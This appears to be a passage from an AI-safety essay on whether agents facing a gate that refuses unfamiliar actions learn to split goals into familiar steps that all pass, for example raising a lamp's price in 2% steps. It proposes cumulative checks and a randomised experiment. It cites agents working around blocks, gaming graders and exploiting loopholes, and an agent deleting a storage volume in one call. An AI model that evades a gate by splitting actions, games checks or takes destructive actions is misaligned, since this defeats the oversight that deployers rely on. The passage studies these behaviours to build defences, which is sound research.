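*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a stricter condition. In one of its experiments, models learn to open chests with a key, which usually works, and can switch to a hammer when the key fails. Training strengthened the skill of switching only if switching succeeded often enough across the whole run of problems. When it was rare, training kept rewarding the key and cut the original model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. By analogy, a gate that refused one call in 10,000 during training might make an agent less likely to look for another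 way, while one that interrupted a quarter of its tasks would give it many chances to learn to do so. The paper also found that training reinforced a general skill rather than a choice of tool for one chest, so an agent that learned to switch after harmless refusals might also switch after a justified one.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. If a developer put the same gate in front of thousands of different training tasks, splitting jobs until every call passed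 would work in all of them, so training might favour that strategy too, though neither work examined this case.

Models can find weaknesses in a training environment without being told to look. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games, each with a deliberate loophole, such as a score that the model could tamper with or a test that it graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. A gate that checks only single steps also has a loophole, because a model could split a job into steps that all pass, though this may be harder to discover than raising its own grade.

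A threshold on single transactions can change how people divide up their business, much as the drift claim predicts. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This became common enough for Congress to make it a crime in 1986. But those customers knew the threshold and had a reason to avoid a report, while the shop's agent usually learns about the gate only when the gate refuses an action, and it gains nothing from secrecy.

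Agents often keep trying when a barrier stops them. Codex did this when Sophos's software blocked its download, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in many of OpenAI's test runs. But neither clearly moved towards familiar steps.

None of these studies compares the plans of agents with and without a novelty gate. The indirect evidence suggests that an agent is likely to shift toward familiar steps within a single run if it keeps trying after a refusal and can break its goal into such steps. Training could plausibly make this shift last if refusals are common during training, but the size of that lasting effect is unknown.

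### Reasons to expect less, or to mind less

Agents split large jobs into steps whether or not new actions are gated, because that is how large jobs get done. For example, an agent moves a wiki page by page because the wiki consists of pages. Deployers who notice their agent reaching new goals through familiar calls therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of their gate.

Small steps can also be safer than large ones. If the agent moves the wiki a page at a time, someone can check the first ten pages and stop it if the tables are wrong, but if it uses one call that imports everything and deletes the original, a person has to judge the whole move in advance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's storage volume did it in a single call. Deleting the same files one by one would at least have left time to notice. A gate that pushed agents from large irreversible calls towards small reversible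 ones would therefore help the shop. The drift is harmful only if the steps hide an overall result that the shop would have refused, as they do with the lamp.

A refused agent may also ask for help or stop. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around barriers much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that training can reduce this tendency. Claude Code hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row. In the example with two plans, an agent that asked a manager after the first refusal would still do 20% of its jobs piecemeal, and the manager could approve the direct plan for the rest.

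This reply is weaker for agents that rarely ask, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Pochampally's study. Such an agent will either give up or try something else, and a developer who rewards finished tasks trains it to do the latter.

### What evidence of intent would look like

The American law on splitting deposits applies only to people who do it to evade the report. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and banks it every evening has broken no law, although her deposits may look just like those of someone who has. Similarly, 40 price rises of 2% cannot show whether the agent was avoiding the 5% limit or following a competitor.

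Machine learning has many examples of behaviour that seemed to have one purpose but had another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent had learned to run to the right, regardless of the coin.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model tries to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

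A researcher could use the same method with a gate, teaching one copy of an agent that the gate checks the amount of each refund and another copy that it checks the recipient. The real gate would be the same for both. Each copy then has to refund a customer €900. If only the copy that believes the gate checks amounts splits the refund, the agent's belief about the gate has affected its plan.

Even then, the agent might have an innocent reason for splitting the payment: it might take the limit to mean that the shop prefers small refunds. The researcher should also tell some copies that the manager wants to see every customer whose refunds total more than €500. An agent that still splits the €900 and doesn't tell the manager knows what the gate is for and is acting against it. The evidence is even stronger if the agent splits payments before it has ever been refused, and stops when it believes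 the gate is off. A remark in its written reasoning, such as "smaller amounts will pass", would be a useful lead but weaker evidence than a difference between the copies, because a model's account of its reasons can be wrong.

### Judging the whole plan

A deployer can guard against harmful cumulative changes without knowing whether agents make them deliberately or by drift. The simplest method is to check what the agent has changed as well as how. For the lamp, the gate would compare the current price with the last one a manager approved. It should read both prices from the database, because an agent's summary of its goal, such as "keep our prices competitive", could describe a 2% rise or a 121% one.

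Osogami doubts that checks on the state of the world can protect against catastrophe, because nobody can define or observe everything that matters in an open-ended environment. Researchers have proposed several measures of an agent's impact, such as how much its actions reduce its ability to achieve other goals later, but he notes that these work only in fairly simple environments, such as simulated grids. His objection applies much less to checking the price of a lamp, because the price is one number in one table.

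A check on the end state would raise a false alarm for the wiki, because the company's documents have never been in a different program. But a manager could deal with the alarm once, before the move, and the 3,600 calls would need no further attention. The check must describe the end state coarsely, because if the gate compared whole plans call by call, almost every long plan would be new. Ten steps, each chosen from five routine calls, can form almost ten million plans.

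Cumulative limits suit changes that add up or multiply. The shop could hold any price change that would make

$$\prod_i (1 + r_i) > 1 + L,$$

where the $r_i$ are all the changes since a manager last approved the price, including the proposed one, and $L$ is the permitted total. With rises of 2% and a limit of 10%, the fifth rise would need approval, because $1.02^5 \approx 1.104$.

The alarm depends on when the formula starts counting and what it adds up. If the formula counted only the last 90 days, the agent could raise the lamp's price four times in every 90 days without an alarm, and the price would double in a little over two years. A limit for each product would allow a 9% rise on every product in the shop at once, which customers would notice more than one expensive lamp.

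More generally, the gate can watch for events that depend on the agent's whole history, like those in the precedent theorem. Examples are "the price of a product has passed 1.5 times its approved level" and "the agent has now edited more than half of the wiki". The gate can usually detect these events from a running total, without searching the full history each time. When it raises an alarm, it should show the reviewer that total. A manager will probably approve "raise price by 2%", but might not approve the same change if it is described as "raise price to 51% above the level you approved in March".

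Someone still has to choose the events and totals. Osogami proposes a rule that avoids this choice by limiting how many actions an agent may take without a person involved. In its simplest form, if experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions have very low risk, the agent may take $T$. If the shop applied this to the wiki, a limit of 100 calls would stop the agent for a check 36 times. The rule would not help with the lamp, since each weekly run is only a few calls long. It also extends the limit the way the agent raised the price, by a small step from the last accepted value. It is safe only if someone collects new evidence at each length, and if harm appears only in very long sequences, there may be no sign of it in shorter ones.

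Checks on totals also help if agents do adapt to gates. Limiting the total price rise selects for agents that keep prices down, as the shop wanted, whereas limiting only single rises selects for agents that raise prices in small steps. Agents could still learn to exploit any total that the shop forgot to limit.

### An experiment on drift

A randomised experiment could test whether a gate makes agents use more piecemeal plans. It would need about 300 harmless jobs in a simulated shop, each with a new goal and two routes to it. The direct route would include one call of a kind absent from the record, and the piecemeal route would use only familiar calls. The researchers should first confirm that, without a gate, both routes work equally well and the agent sometimes chooses each.

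They would then assign runs at random to three conditions:

| Condition | What happens to the agent's calls |
|---|---|
| No gate | The system carries out every call |
| Novelty gate | The gate refuses calls of a kind absent from the record |
| Random gate | A program refuses calls at random, at the same rate as the novelty gate |

The random gate controls for the possibility that refusals of any kind might make an agent work in smaller steps. Only a difference in the agent's behaviour under the novelty gate and the random gate would show that it moves towards familiar calls in particular. All refusals should have the same wording, and in every condition the agent should be free to ask a simulated manager or to stop.

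The main measure would be the share of all runs, including failed ones, in which the agent reaches the new goal through familiar calls alone. A program can check this from the trace and the final state of the simulated shop. The researchers should also record the agent's first plan, before any refusal. If first plans are the same in all conditions but final plans differ, the difference comes from retries. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 290 independent runs in each condition.

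A second stage would test the effect of training. The researchers would train copies of an open model on a different set of jobs, some under each condition, and then test every copy with no gate. If the copies trained under the novelty gate still chose more piecemeal plans, training would have changed the agent itself. The sample size would be the number of trained copies, because hundreds of test runs from one copy are little evidence of what another training run would produce. If results from copies trained in the same way had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about six copies per condition could detect a difference of 10 points between conditions.

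The researchers should decide beforehand what result would count against the drift claim. They could reasonably rule out drift of practical importance if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the novelty gate and the random gate lies below 5 percentage points. That would take more runs than the search for a 10-point rise, roughly 1,000 in each condition if the true difference is zero. The shop could run a small version of the first stage itself, since that stage needs only a test system and the agent the shop already uses.
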